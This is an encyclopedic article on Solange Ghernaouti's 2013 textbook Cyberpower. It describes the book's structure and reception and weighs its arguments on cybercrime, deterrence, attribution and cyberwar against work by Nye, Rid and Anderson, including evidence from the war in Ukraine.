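# Solange Ghernaouti's Cyberpower: Crime, Conflict and Security in Cyberspace

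## The book, its author and its reception

*Cyberpower: Crime, Conflict and Security in Cyberspace* is a 2013 textbook by Solange Ghernaouti, a professor of computer security at the University of Lausanne in Switzerland. It covers crime on computer networks, hostile action between states over those networks, and how companies and governments protect themselves. Ghernaouti treats these as one field and calls for an international treaty in the last chapter.

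EPFL Press, an academic publisher in Lausanne, released the book on 26 March 2013 in its Forensic Sciences series. CRC Press, a technical publisher in the Taylor & Francis group, issued it under a second ISBN, and the University of Chicago Press also distributed it. Catalogues spell "Cyberpower" as either one word or two, and give the author's name as either Ghernaouti or Ghernaouti-Hélie. The library record for the e-book lists it under computer security, cyberterrorism and cybercrime, and also under criminology, which is fair given how much of the book concerns crime. The book came out about ten weeks before Edward Snowden's first disclosures about American surveillance, which changed what the public knew about states' activity online.

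### The author

Ghernaouti was born in Algeria in 1958 to French parents. She designed telecommunications networks before she specialised in protecting them, according to *A pioneer of cyberspace*, a profile in the Swiss research magazine *Horizons* (Brocard, 2017). She received her doctorate in computing and telecommunications from the University of Paris VI in 1986. The next year, aged 28, she became the first woman professor at Lausanne's business school, where she was still teaching when Brocard interviewed her thirty years later.

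Her teaching probably explains some of the book's breadth. In 2001 she co-founded a Lausanne programme on law, crime and the security of new technologies, which became a master's degree in 2006. Students on such a course need some criminal law, investigative method and network engineering, and few textbooks in any one of these fields cover the other two. The EPFL Press biography also lists her as a visiting professor of sociology in Geneva.

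The interest in treaties has more to do with her work as an adviser. In 2007 and 2008 she sat on the High-Level Experts Group, about 100 experts who advised the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, on cybersecurity. She led its work on capacity building, meaning the training and institutions a country needs before it can secure its networks or prosecute offenders. The ITU also published her *Cybersecurity Guide for Developing Countries* in 2006, with a third edition in 2009. The treaty idea is older than the book, since she and the Norwegian judge Stein Schjølberg put forward *A Global Treaty on Cybersecurity and Cybercrime* in 2009 and revised it in 2011. Brocard reports that she was still pursuing the idea in 2017, campaigning for a "Geneva Declaration of Cyberspace" that would set out the rights of internet users and the limits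 of acceptable conduct.

Before *Cyberpower*, Ghernaouti had written two books in French, *Sécurité informatique et réseaux* (2006) on computer security and *La cybercriminalité* on cybercrime. She also wrote *Information Security Evaluation: A Holistic Approach* (2011) in English with Igli Tashi, a former doctoral student who later ran computer security at a Swiss cantonal bank. That book was a forerunner of *Cyberpower*'s chapters on how organisations should manage risk.

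### Basic terms

Cyberspace means the connected computers, networks, software and data through which people and organisations communicate and act. In her French essay *Le cyberespace*, Ghernaouti describes it as a technological extension of our surroundings, an ecosystem ruled by the market and the strongest players. In her view, it is neither better nor worse than the society it reflects.

Cybercrime is crime that targets computer systems or uses them as tools. Examples include breaking into a company's server to copy its customer files and running an old confidence trick by email. Many criminals rely on a botnet, a network of infected computers that someone controls remotely without their owners' knowledge.

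The sixth chapter of the book includes a two-page section, "Cybercrime or cyber conflict?", on the boundary between the two. Cyberconflict is hostile action through computer networks for political, military or economic ends, either short of war or as part of it. For example, the operator of a botnet could make a bank's website collapse by ordering every machine in the botnet to request pages at the same moment. The attack is a cybercrime if the operator then demands money to stop, but it is cyberconflict if a government ordered it to weaken a rival during a border dispute. In both cases the bank's engineers see traffic from thousands of infected home computers, so attribution, or establishing who carried out or ordered a cyberattack, requires more than finding where the traffic came from.

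The choice of a bank also matters because banking is part of critical infrastructure, the systems a society cannot do without, along with electricity, health care and communications. Cyberpower is the power that comes from controlling information infrastructure, answering attacks on it and keeping it secure. The abstract in the University of Lausanne's repository describes cyberpower as a means for organisations "both legitimate and criminal" to show what they can do, so a well-equipped gang has some of it, as states do.

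Cybersecurity governance covers the rules, responsibilities and institutions through which an organisation or state manages digital risk. In a company, for example, it determines who decides which data to back up and who is accountable when customer records leak.

When Ghernaouti wrote, the main international agreement in the field was the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, which entered into force on 1 July 2004. According to the ITU, 21 states had ratified it by January 2008 and another 22 had signed without ratifying. Governments at the UN's information-society summit in Tunis recognised it as a regional initiative, which left room for people who wanted a global agreement.

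### Structure and weighting

The main text of *Cyberpower* runs to 424 pages in 13 chapters, followed by an 18-page glossary, four pages of references and an index. The page numbers in the contents list show roughly how much space Ghernaouti gave each subject.

| Chapters | Subject | Pages | Share of main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The digital society, its risks, and the internet as a setting for crime | 54 | 13% |
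| 3–5 | Crimes against persons, assets and states | 88 | 21% |
| 6 | Cyberconflict, cyberwar and cyberpower | 34 | 8% |
| 7–8 | Cybercriminals and their tools | 78 | 18% |
| 9–10 | Fighting and investigating cybercrime | 74 | 17% |
| 11–12 | Security and governance in organisations | 72 | 17% |
| 13 | Prospects for a global response | 24 | 6% |

The first two chapters set out what a networked society stands to lose and why the internet suits criminals. Chapters 3 to 5 group offences by victim, covering fraud and identity theft against individuals, crimes against business assets, and attacks that affect states. Ghernaouti doesn't turn to conflict until about a third of the way through the book. She returns to crime in chapter 7, which classifies offenders and includes portraits of hackers. Chapter 8, the longest at 50 pages, covers their methods and their black market.

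The next four chapters are about responses. Chapter 9 deals with law and international cooperation and includes a section headed "Strengthening legislation is not enough". Chapter 10 covers digital evidence and investigations, including those a company carries out on its own premises. Chapters 11 and 12 move from crime to management, covering risk assessment, security policy and technical tools, with a single page on security as a competitive advantage. Chapter 13 covers the treaty.

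Despite its title, *Cyberpower* is mostly a textbook on crime and security management. Crime, criminals and the response to them (chapters 3 to 5 and 7 to 10) fill 240 pages, or 57% of the main text. The chapter on conflict and cyberpower fills 34 pages, with four on cyberwar proper and eight on information war. The word "cyberpower" appears in the chapter's title but in none of its section headings. Chapter 5, on states as victims, covers some of the same ground, but the two chapters together make up only about 12% of the text.

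The treaty section is even shorter, at ten pages (407 to 416). Ghernaouti gives 18 pages to a survey of basic attacks and 15 to security tools. Ten pages leave little room for the case for a world treaty, let alone for its terms, its enforcement and the objections to it. But space is a crude measure of importance, and a proposal at the end of a long book may well be what the author most wants readers to remember.

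The book is structured as a course text. Each chapter opens with a section called "Understanding the context" and closes with exercises. Most chapters have a summary just before the exercises, which in chapter 2 consists of ten tips. EPFL Press also advertises case studies, though only one section in the contents list is called a case study, three pages of material from the FBI.

The prose is brisk and rather categorical, judging by the opening of chapter 4, *Cybercrimes Against Assets*. Ghernaouti calls cybercrime "the natural extension of ordinary criminal activity" and writes that "the Internet can be seen as a high-crime zone". She adds that companies are probably helping crime to grow there by moving business online. This is plausible, since more commerce means more to steal, but she gives no figure for it, and a reader cannot tell from the passage whether crime grew faster than commerce.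 The omission is more acceptable in an introductory text than it would be in a research monograph.

### A "non-political" book with a treaty in it

Routledge, another Taylor & Francis imprint, advertises the book's approach as "non-political, non-partisan, and non-governmental", which is odd because the book ends with recommendations on what governments should agree on. A longer version of the sales text, from the library supplier Gale, helps explain the phrase. According to that version, most books on cybercrime come from national security or political experts, who rarely propose an integrated approach. This suggests that the phrase describes the author's standpoint. Ghernaouti is a university engineer, not a defence ministry strategist, and no chapter or section heading in the book names a country as the offender.

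The phrase is wrong as a description of the book's contents. The section title, "For an international treaty: a contribution to stability in cyberspace", is a recommendation to governments, which alone can conclude a treaty, on a question that divided them in 2013. EPFL Press describes cyberpower as among the most significant "political, economic and technological issues" of the century. Ghernaouti's remark elsewhere that the strongest players rule cyberspace is also a political judgement, and a reasonable one. "Non-governmental" needs qualification too, because she had advised a UN agency and was a lieutenant-colonel in the reserve of the French gendarmerie from 2012 to 2017. "Non-partisan" is the most accurate part of the claim, since none of this makes her partisan and one can favour a treaty without favouring any of the states that would sign it.

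The copywriter may have been working from an early plan of the book. Routledge gives its length as 220 pages, about half the real figure, and lists a final chapter called "Cyberspace: Protection of a Shared Asset", while the printed book ends with "Cyberconflict & Cybercrime: Prospects for a Global Response". The phrase is not in EPFL Press's description. It would be unwise to treat it as Ghernaouti's own account of her method.

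### Reception

No signed review of the book has been found in *Computing Reviews*, the American library magazine *Choice* or the French and Swiss press, although a specialist journal may have published one. The French bookseller Eyrolles added a two-sentence note to its listing that describes the book as an overview of cyberconflict and cyberattack, without praising or criticizing it.

Journals did review comparable books in those years. *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, a US Air Force journal, covered *Cybersecurity and Cyberwar* (2014), an introduction by P. W. Singer and Allan Friedman. In the Canadian journal *Études internationales*, Basset (2012) reviewed *Cyberattaque et cyberdéfense*, Daniel Ventre's 2011 French book. Both books have war or defence in the title and clearly suit journals of strategy and international relations. Ghernaouti's book may have had fewer reviewers because it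 is too managerial for strategists and too broad for most criminologists or engineers, though this is a guess.

EPFL Press lists an October 2013 interview with Ghernaouti about cyberspace as a territory to conquer and the scene of a secret struggle between nations. Peking University Press reportedly published a Chinese translation of *Cyberpower* in 2018. In January of that year, the second edition of her French book *La cybercriminalité*, subtitled *Les nouvelles armes de pouvoir* ("the new weapons of power"), won a prize for the best book on cybercrime at the International Forum on Cybersecurity in Lille. The prize is evidence of her standing in the French-speaking security world, though it was for a different book. It is unclear how many lecturers have assigned *Cyberpower*, which includes exercises.

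## How the book explains cybercrime and proposes to reduce it

Ghernaouti-Helie sorts cybercrimes by whether they target persons, assets or states. ITU's *Cybersecurity guide for developing countries* (2006), which she wrote before the book, has examples that fit each group. Identity theft, in which a thief uses someone else's name and card details to buy goods online, is a crime against a person. Blackmailing a company by threatening to destroy its data is a crime against assets. An attack on the electricity supply harms the state, because most other essential services need power.

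The book sorts crimes by victim, but the groups overlap. Fraud has sections in both the chapter on persons and the chapter on assets. When a thief empties a bank account, both the customer and the bank that refunds the money may count as victims. The overlap matters little in a textbook, where the sorting helps students see who needs protecting, but it would cause double counting in a survey of losses.

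To count losses, *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) sorts crimes by how much they depend on the internet. It separates traditional crimes that have moved online, such as tax fraud, from "transitional" crimes that the internet has changed substantially, such as card fraud, and from crimes that could not exist without the internet. It puts "platform crimes" in a separate group. Someone who runs a botnet and rents it to fraudsters commits a platform crime but may never take money from a victim directly, so this person does not clearly fit into any of Ghernaouti's three victim chapters.

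### Offenders and their market

Ghernaouti classifies offenders in chapter 7 of the book. Earlier, in the 2006 ITU guide, she divided hackers into professionals, who work for money, and amateurs, who mostly want recognition. The professionals include business competitors, hired hackers and some civil servants. The amateurs include technical enthusiasts, pranksters and activists, though she concedes that the activists are often more professional than amateur.

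The classification is meant to help defenders, who have to know whom they are defending against. A prankster will probably give up on a well-protected network and try another, but a competitor who wants one particular design will keep trying. Ghernaouti warns, though, that the type of attack doesn't reveal the motive. Her example is a fifteen-year-old called "Mafia Boy", who in 2000 overwhelmed well-known websites with requests. If he had done it after 11 September 2001, she writes, people might have called it cyberterrorism at once.

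Chapter 8 includes 11 pages on the black market. In an article for the magazine *ERCIM News*, Ghernaouti-Hélie calls cybercriminals "rational beings that follow the laws of the market". She says their black markets work like ordinary ones and supply the whole chain of crime. A fraudster can therefore buy stolen passwords without knowing how to break into a computer. The comparison still fits, as *Cybercrime Inc*, Salvaneschi's 2026 article in the University of St. Gallen's magazine, describes gangs that rent out hacking tools and run help desks for victims negotiating a ransom.

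### Effort, risk and profit

If offenders respond to profit, a government can reduce crime by making it less profitable. Ghernaouti thinks stronger legislation "is not enough" to do this. In chapter 9 she proposes "an integrative approach and a global strategy", which has to combine law, technology, organisation and education.

Her reasons are clearer in the 2006 ITU guide. She argued that existing laws covered many of the things hackers did, but that the police lacked the staff and equipment to enforce them. Digital evidence doesn't last, and requests for help from another country's police take longer than the attack did. She was just as doubtful about relying on technology alone. A company gains nothing by encrypting data in transit, for example, if it then stores the data unprotected.

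She set out how the combined approach should work in her part of Schjolberg and Ghernaouti-Hélie (2011), *A Global Treaty on Cybersecurity and Cybercrime*. There are three aims:

- Technical and procedural security should increase the effort a crime takes.
- Effective police, courts and international cooperation should increase the risk the criminal perceives.
- Better management of information and other valuable resources should lower the profit the criminal expects.

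The third is the vaguest. A plausible example is a shop that deletes card numbers after each sale, so that a thief who gets in finds less to sell.

This example uses invented numbers. A fraud campaign takes $500 from each of 20 victims, or $10,000 in all. It costs $1,000 to run and carries a 1% chance of a $100,000 penalty, which is an expected penalty of $1,000. Subtracting the running cost and the expected penalty from the takings leaves an expected profit of $8,000. Suppose better security then halves the number of victims and triples the running cost, while better policing raises the chance of the penalty to 5%.

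| Change | Takings | Running cost | Expected penalty | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $8,000 |
| Half the victims | $5,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Triple the cost | $10,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| 5% chance of penalty | $10,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| All three | $5,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 | −$3,000 |

With these numbers, no single change makes the fraud unprofitable, but the three together do. Prevention also makes the police's job easier. When it halves the number of victims and triples the cost of the campaign, any chance of the penalty above 2% is enough to make the fraud unprofitable, compared with 9% without prevention.

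If the fraudster lives in a country that never prosecutes, the expected penalty is zero and the campaign earns $2,000 even with the better security. Ghernaouti calls such countries "digital paradises" and wants a treaty partly so that every state will have laws it can enforce. The model also assumes that offenders weigh costs against gains, which is reasonable for people who sell stolen card numbers but much less so for Mafia Boy.

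### Who has to do what

Ghernaouti divides the work in the 2011 text into five "dimensions", each with its own group of people.

Ghernaouti assigns the political dimension to governments, which have to understand how crime and security affect economic development, decide on general protective measures and pay for them. She also wants each country to have a national strategy and a central point of contact for foreign counterparts.

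On the legal side, legislators have to write laws that their own courts can enforce and that are compatible with other countries' laws. Ghernaouti suggests the Budapest Convention as a model. Police, prosecutors and judges need training in digital evidence, including how to recover deleted files and connect a trace on a computer to a person.

The organisational dimension is for managers, including those of small firms. They have to identify what is valuable, assess the threats to it, set a policy and check that staff follow it. They should also be able to work with the police and with technical specialists, which is hard if nobody in the firm has ever reported a crime.

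Engineers and other computing professionals are responsible for the technological dimension. They should reduce the number of weaknesses in their systems and build security tools that are affordable and easy to use. Ghernaouti also wants outsiders to be able to audit these tools, so that customers don't have to rely on the seller's claims.

The social dimension covers ordinary citizens, who should recognise common threats such as viruses and fraud and behave accordingly. Ghernaouti wants security taught from school through university because she thinks awareness alone doesn't enable people to act safely.

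The book's division of the work into five dimensions is sensible, and it corrects the common habit of leaving security to the technical department. But it sets no priorities. Ghernaouti begins all five dimensions with what people should understand, and a minister who could afford either twenty detectives or a school programme would get no help from the list in choosing between them.

### Managing risk inside an organisation

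Chapter 12 of *Cyberpower* applies the approach to a single organisation, and the 2006 ITU guide explains the steps.

The organisation first lists what it needs to protect and estimates the risk to each item, meaning how likely damage is and how much harm it would do. It then compares each risk, expressed in money, with the cost of reducing it. A clinic, for example, might decide that losing its patient records would be a disaster, while losing its public website for a day would be a nuisance. The security policy sets rules based on these judgements and names the people responsible for them. The organisation chooses its measures only after this policy is in place. The clinic might keep a separate copy of the patient records and limit who can open them, but spend very little on the website.

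The order matters because many firms start with the last step, buying products. Ghernaouti calls this "a disorganized stampede to get security tools" and argues that budget size is a poor measure of a security policy. She also admits that managers have no ready way to calculate the return on security spending, even though they know the cost, because the main benefit is losses that never happen.

Ghernaouti observes in the guide that criminals tend to attack the most vulnerable, and advises organisations to be better protected than those around them. This is good advice for a single firm, but it may do little for society because the criminal can move on to another firm. Total crime falls only if attacks become harder or less rewarding almost everywhere, or if the police catch the criminal.

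Firms also make the police's job harder by not reporting attacks. In the guide, Ghernaouti cites an estimate that the authorities and the public may know of no more than 12% of cybercrime. Some victims never notice the attack, while others fear bad publicity or doubt that the police can help. Even when detectives are skilled, criminals have little reason to fear arrest if their victims don't report the crime.

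### Prevention or policing

It is hard to tell whether a programme like this works. In *We need a Cyberspace Treaty*, Ghernaouti-Hélie (2010) conceded that reliable and complete statistics on cybercrime are difficult to establish, and that poor knowledge could lead people to overestimate or underestimate how much security they need. A year later, she and Schjolberg wrote that evaluating the effect of a security culture is "very difficult" and that no real method existed for doing so. Yet they also wrote that "we know" economies will suffer in the long term if governments and companies don't support such a culture soon. That prediction may be right, but by their own account nobody had the evidence for it.

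Anderson and colleagues offer the strongest alternative. The UK Ministry of Defence asked for their study after a report for the Cabinet Office put the annual cost of cybercrime to Britain at £27 billion, which many experts did not believe. They estimated that purely online crimes cost a typical citizen only tens of pence a year in direct losses, while indirect and defence costs might be ten times what the criminals earned. They concluded that society should spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on "hunting down cyber-criminals and throwing them in jail".

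The most striking example is a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010. It earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. The comparison is slightly unfair because the income came from only a third of the spam, while the spending was meant to stop all of it. But even if the rest earned money at the same rate, spammers made only about $8 million, less than a hundredth of the amount spent on prevention.

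These ratios don't prove that the defences were a waste. Spam may earn so little because filters stop most of it, and nobody knows what spammers would make without them. Anderson and colleagues also count law enforcement as a defence cost, so high defence spending alone isn't an argument for more police. Their better argument is that a small number of gangs are responsible for many incidents, so arresting one gang protects everybody, whereas an antivirus subscription protects one customer. They add that inflated counts of attackers had led some police forces to think the problem was too large and diffuse to tackle.

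Most of the team repeated the study seven years later. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) reports that about half of all property crime, by volume and by value, had moved online. *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), a post on the researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, notes that ransomware and business email fraud had grown, while payment fraud had doubled but fallen slightly as a share of payments. The researchers' advice was much the same as before, because most cybercriminals still operated with impunity. Schneier's *The Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) quotes the paper's abstract, which singles out the failure to prosecute people who run infrastructure for other criminals, the platform offenders whom Ghernaouti's classification by victim tends to hide.

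The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Ghernaouti wants criminals to fear arrest, and the book has about as many pages on fighting and investigating crime as on security in organisations. They disagree about how to spend any additional money. On mass fraud and spam, Anderson and colleagues have the better case, since a few arrests could spare millions of people a small loss each. Prevention deserves priority where a single attack could do lasting harm, as in a hospital or a power station, because an arrest afterwards doesn't undo the damage. More money for the police will also achieve little if the suspects live in a country that won't cooperate. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and blame a lack of Russian cooperation for the failure to arrest the spammers.

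### Whether attacks are getting easier

Prevention has to make attacks harder more quickly than technology makes them easier, and recent evidence is discouraging. Saillofest (2026), in *L'IA fait changer d'échelle les menaces cyber*, reports figures from the International Monetary Fund on exploited software flaws. In more than 70% of cases in 2026, based on partial data, the software's makers had almost no time to fix the flaw before someone used it, up from just over 50% in 2025. The IMF attributes the rise partly to AI, which lets criminals and states launch more attacks, faster and on a larger scale.

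These figures measure speed, which is only a rough guide to effort, and they cover only the flaws that attackers used. They have little bearing on frauds that work by deceiving people. Still, they weaken the standard advice to install security updates promptly. In 2006, Ghernaouti described a race between administrators and hackers to act on newly published flaws, and noted that administrators rarely had time to install every update. They can't win that race if the attack comes before the update exists.

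If AI brought the cost of the fraud in the invented example back down to $1,000 and the number of victims back up to 20, the campaign would earn $4,000 on average, even with a 5% chance of the penalty. It would lose money only if that chance rose above 9%. Better defences, including ones that use AI, could push the cost up again. Until they do, the police have to provide more of the deterrence, which supports Anderson and colleagues' side of the argument.

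## From crime to conflict and cyberpower

The book's title refers to the claim that whoever controls the networks people depend on can affect what those people can do. In the abstract, Ghernaouti-Helie calls cyberspace an "economic and military battlefield" and writes that control of its infrastructure "offers real power". States want this power, as do companies seeking an advantage over competitors and criminals seeking money.

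Chapter 6 of Cyberpower begins with "From cybercrime to cyberwar", then covers cyberwar, information war and cyberterrorism, which it treats as "a particular kind of cyberconflict", before returning to the boundary between crime and conflict. This order suggests that Ghernaouti sees crime and conflict as a continuum.

A government can use cyberpower without attacking anyone's computers. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, China cut off text messages, international calls and almost all websites for 19 million residents. The example comes from *Cyber Power* (2010), an essay by the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye, who defines the term differently from Ghernaouti. For Nye, cyber power is the ability to get the outcomes one wants by using connected information resources. These resources include networks, software and skilled people, but in his view power depends on what their owner can achieve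 with them.

The 2007 attacks on Estonia show why the difference matters. After Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded its networks with requests and disrupted internet access for several weeks. The attackers had some cyberpower by Ghernaouti's definition, since they could interfere with a country's infrastructure. But by Nye's definition they had little power over the issue that had angered them, because Estonia did not move the memorial back.

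Nye also includes less visible uses of power, such as filtering out an idea before people can discuss it or getting everyone to adopt one's own software standard. He agrees with Ghernaouti that cheap technology gives small groups more influence online than they could have at sea or in the air, but insists that this is "not the same as equalization". Criminals have a share of cyberpower, as Ghernaouti says, but usually a small one. Anyone can rent a botnet for a few hundred dollars and take down a website, while breaking into a well-defended military system may require a large intelligence agency.

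### The same tools in different hands

Ghernaouti explains the reasoning behind the continuum most clearly in *Menaces, conflits dans le cyberespace et cyberpouvoir* (2011), an article for a French corporate-security journal. The argument starts with the tools attackers use. Mercenaries, or hackers paid by a state, use the same software and know-how as criminals. They usually learn by attacking civilian targets, which earns them money and lets them charge more later. Activists can find instructions and attack tools on websites. An army could also use a botnet, and Ghernaouti compares the infected computers to infiltrated soldiers taking orders from a distance.

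These tools also hide the person using them. An attack passes through other people's machines, often in neutral or allied countries, and the person who launched it may be working for someone else. The victim may be unable to tell whether the attacker is an army, a criminal gang, a terrorist group or a lone hacker. Ghernaouti concludes that the distinction between civil and military is becoming less clear, particularly as armies now use civilian networks and need the experience of police who investigate cybercrime.

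The conclusion is right about what a victim can know during an attack, but less convincing about the attackers, since a soldier under orders and a thief have different employers and aims even if they use the same software. States do take advantage of the confusion. In *Hand and Glove* (2025), a study listed by the research consortium EuRepoC, Jakob Bund examines how Russia, China and North Korea increasingly use hackers from outside the state.

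Ghernaouti's examples support the argument unevenly. She cites Russia's action against Estonia as a case of a state ordering an attack, a more definite claim than is justified given her warnings about attribution. Nye reports that many people blamed "patriotic hackers" in Russia, and that the government seemed to have helped them while keeping deniability. Many of the attacks on Estonia and, a year later, Georgia passed through American servers.

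Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, is better evidence that code can destroy things. It targeted industrial control systems and wrecked more than 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Many analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Ghernaouti uses it to show the internet becoming an instrument of destruction. But the centrifuges had no internet connection, so disconnecting a system is evidently not enough to protect it.

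Her third case, WikiLeaks, involved no sabotage. She compares its 2010 disclosures about the Iraq war with CNN's live coverage of the first Gulf War because both influenced public opinion, though with different motives. Information can therefore serve as a weapon without malicious code. She recognises that some people consider such a leak an act of war and others free speech. Putting it on the continuum broadens the idea of conflict considerably, since a newspaper that embarrassed a government during a war would belong there too.

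### Counting China's internet users

Ghernaouti's interest in ordinary users leads to the weakest argument in the article. She quotes the sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin, who held that people are the only wealth, and supposes that the number of potential "cyberagents" reflects a country's strength. China had 477 million internet users in March 2011, so she ranks it first for potential cyber force, provided those users all share the same patriotic feeling.

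A country's number of internet users is a poor measure of its cyber capability. Most people who shop or send messages online could not design anything like Stuxnet. If, hypothetically, one in 100,000 Chinese users had the necessary skill, China would have 4,770 such people, fewer than the 5,000 in a country with 50 million users and one expert per 10,000. The number of users is a poor measure even for simple attacks, because the owners of the computers in a botnet don't have to be patriotic or even know they are taking part.

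The patriotic motive may not last, either. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2022), a study of low-level hackers after Russia invaded Ukraine, found that the war had a significant but fairly short-lived effect on their activity. They defaced websites in support of one side or the other, mostly for fun, and other news easily distracted them. If people who already knew how to attack a website soon lost interest, it is hard to imagine hundreds of millions of ordinary users as a standing force.

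A large online population does give a government a different kind of power. Nye lists the size of a country's market among its resources, because companies will obey a government to keep their customers. Google, for example, censored its Chinese search results for four years, until 2010. Ghernaouti seems not to have relied much on the ranking. Later in the article she says it is impossible to know which country is best prepared, and points to America's command of information technology.

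### Deterring an attacker nobody can identify

Ghernaouti also argues that massive cyberattacks have not fully materialised because states can respond in kind, much as nuclear weapons deter nuclear war. She calls this analogy "exaggerated" but still recommends the threat of powerful counterattacks as a proven defence. This seems to contradict her view that attackers are hard to identify, since a country can hardly threaten to retaliate against an unknown enemy.

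The contradiction is only partial, because deterrence doesn't require certainty. Suppose an attack is worth $10 million to a government and retaliation would cost it $50 million. The threat deters it if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 20%. But the victim doesn't want to hit the wrong country. If the victim will retaliate only when it is 90% sure who attacked, and the attacker sees a 10% chance of the victim becoming that sure, the expected cost of retaliation is $5 million and the attack is worth making.

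Nye (2016), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, gives the fullest answer to this problem. He calls attribution "a matter of degree". Governments can combine technical traces with intelligence from spies and other sources, and the attacker never knows how much they have found. Attribution can still be wrong. After hackers stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but by 2015 the US Justice Department had identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. Even a correct attribution may not convince others. When the United States accused North Korea of the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, it was reluctant to reveal its evidence, and many technical experts doubted the accusation.

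Nye therefore considers ways to deter attacks other than punishment. Good defences can make an attack pointless, economic ties can make it harm the attacker too, and shared norms can make it damage the attacker's reputation. None of these depends on proving who was responsible. Ghernaouti similarly appeals to economic ties when she says that nobody would profit from destroying the whole internet. This is a better argument than her nuclear one. Economic ties may restrain China, which would suffer if the American economy collapsed, but they offer less protection against an isolated state or an attack on a single power station.

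Nye gives another reason why the nuclear comparison fails. The United States has tried to prevent every nuclear attack, but nobody expects to prevent every cyberattack. Governments deter most hostile acts online imperfectly, as they deter crime. So Ghernaouti's own work on cybercrime, which considers effort, risk and profit, is a better guide to deterrence than the Cold War.

Some analysts still want more emphasis on punishment. In *Beyond Denial*, the Stimson Center (2025), an American research institute, argues that holding states accountable would deter attacks better than relying on defence. It recommends shared standards of evidence for attribution and coordinated responses to violations. Shared standards would help a victim that needs allies to support its response, but they wouldn't make the evidence easier to obtain.

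It is also doubtful that deterrence explains why there has been no massive attack. Such attacks may simply be hard to carry out. Software owners can fix the flaw an attacker was counting on, and an attacker who doesn't fully understand a network can't be sure what an attack will do to it or how long the effects will last.

### Whether any of this is war

In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013), the political scientist Thomas Rid rejects the idea of cyberwar and divides hostile activity online into espionage, sabotage and subversion (undermining people's trust in an authority). He takes his definition of war from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, under which an act of war must be violent, serve as a means to an end and have a political purpose. Stuxnet was political and had a clear aim, but it broke machines and killed nobody, so Rid counts it as sabotage. The flooding of Estonian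 websites was even further from meeting his definition.

Rid also thinks that talk of war distracts from a non-violent kind of confrontation that may rival violence or even replace it. A state that can disable a factory with code may not need to bomb it. If so, cyberattacks could make some conflicts less deadly, which is easy to miss when every new technique is treated as a weapon of war.

Ghernaouti would reply that worse attacks are possible. In 2011 she wrote that interference with air traffic control, gas pipelines or chemical plants could amount to an act of war and that, like the bombing of Hiroshima, it would not spare civilians. She was comparing who would suffer, not how many would die, but the comparison is still much too strong for anything in her article. Rid's definition could include a cyberattack that kills people, so they disagree mostly about how likely such an attack is,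 and Rid has so far been closer to the truth.

His definition is less helpful for attacks that cause great harm without violence. An attack that cut off electricity for a month would be a national emergency whether or not anyone called it war. Ghernaouti's broader term, cyberconflict, is useful here because it includes hostile acts short of war.

### What happened in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested these ideas in a long war involving a major cyber power. According to the military communications association AFCEA, a senior Ukrainian official explained that an attack on the country's satellite communications at the start of the invasion had a limited effect on operations, because satellites were the backup and the wired connections still worked. The attack had initially seemed to confirm the warnings, and the same official had earlier called it "a really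 huge loss of communications".

Torres-Soriano (2026), in *The war that redefined cyber war*, analysed incidents reported by Ukraine's computer emergency team and examined the most significant operations in detail. He found a great many Russian attacks but little strategic effect. Even the most destructive attacks did temporary, local damage that Ukraine could reverse, while missiles and bombs permanently damaged the same kinds of targets. In an earlier attack, in December 2015, malicious software cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but only for three to six hours.

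The reasons are partly technical. In *Cyber Operations in Russia's War against Ukraine*, Schulze and Kerttunen (2023) point out that malicious software takes time to develop, has uncertain effects and can spread beyond its target, which makes it hard to coordinate with an army. Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty, in *Goodbye Cyberwar*, likewise call cyber operations too slow, too weak or too volatile to be of much strategic value. Cyber operations may become faster, given the IMF's figures on how quickly attackers now exploit software flaws, but they could still be weak or unpredictable.

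Ukraine also defended itself well, after long preparation and with foreign help. Torres-Soriano adds that deterrence played a part, because fear of a response by other means can restrain a cyberattack when there is little doubt about who is behind it. This supports Ghernaouti's belief in deterrence, but in a case where the attribution problem she describes mostly doesn't arise.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative also found that cyber operations had no meaningful battlefield effect in the Israel–Hamas and Israel–Iran conflicts, which suggests that Ukraine may not be a special case. The research organisation CNA (2023) warns against concluding that Russia did little, since it used cyber operations extensively. A large number of attacks is consistent with their having little effect on the war.

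The evidence on information war is mixed. According to the summary of Schulze and Kerttunen's paper on EuRepoC's website, Russian messages aimed at Ukrainian and Western audiences "fell on deaf ears". But Lauren Sukin, in an interview with the London School of Economics' European politics blog, LSE EUROPP (2025), spoke of Russia's "dominance" in information warfare and worried about its effect on alliances. The two judgements are more than two years apart, and persuasion is much harder to measure than physical disruption such as a power cut.

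On the whole, the war in Ukraine supports Rid's view of cyberwar. But it also supports the part of Ghernaouti's definition of cyberpower that covers responding to attacks and keeping systems secure. Torres-Soriano concludes that defensive operations helped Ukraine to survive, and that the main strategic value of cyberspace is in resilience and intelligence. Ghernaouti's definition has held up better than her idea of a "Code war" succeeding the Cold War.

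### Companies, data and AI

Companies hold much of this power in peacetime. In her 2010 article on a cyberspace treaty, Ghernaouti-Hélie observed that nothing online is free, because users of a "so-called 'free service'" give up personal data in exchange. Companies may collect the data without users' knowledge, and both lawful businesses and criminals can profit from it. One person's search history is worth little, but a company that holds millions of them knows a great deal about what people want and how to influence them.

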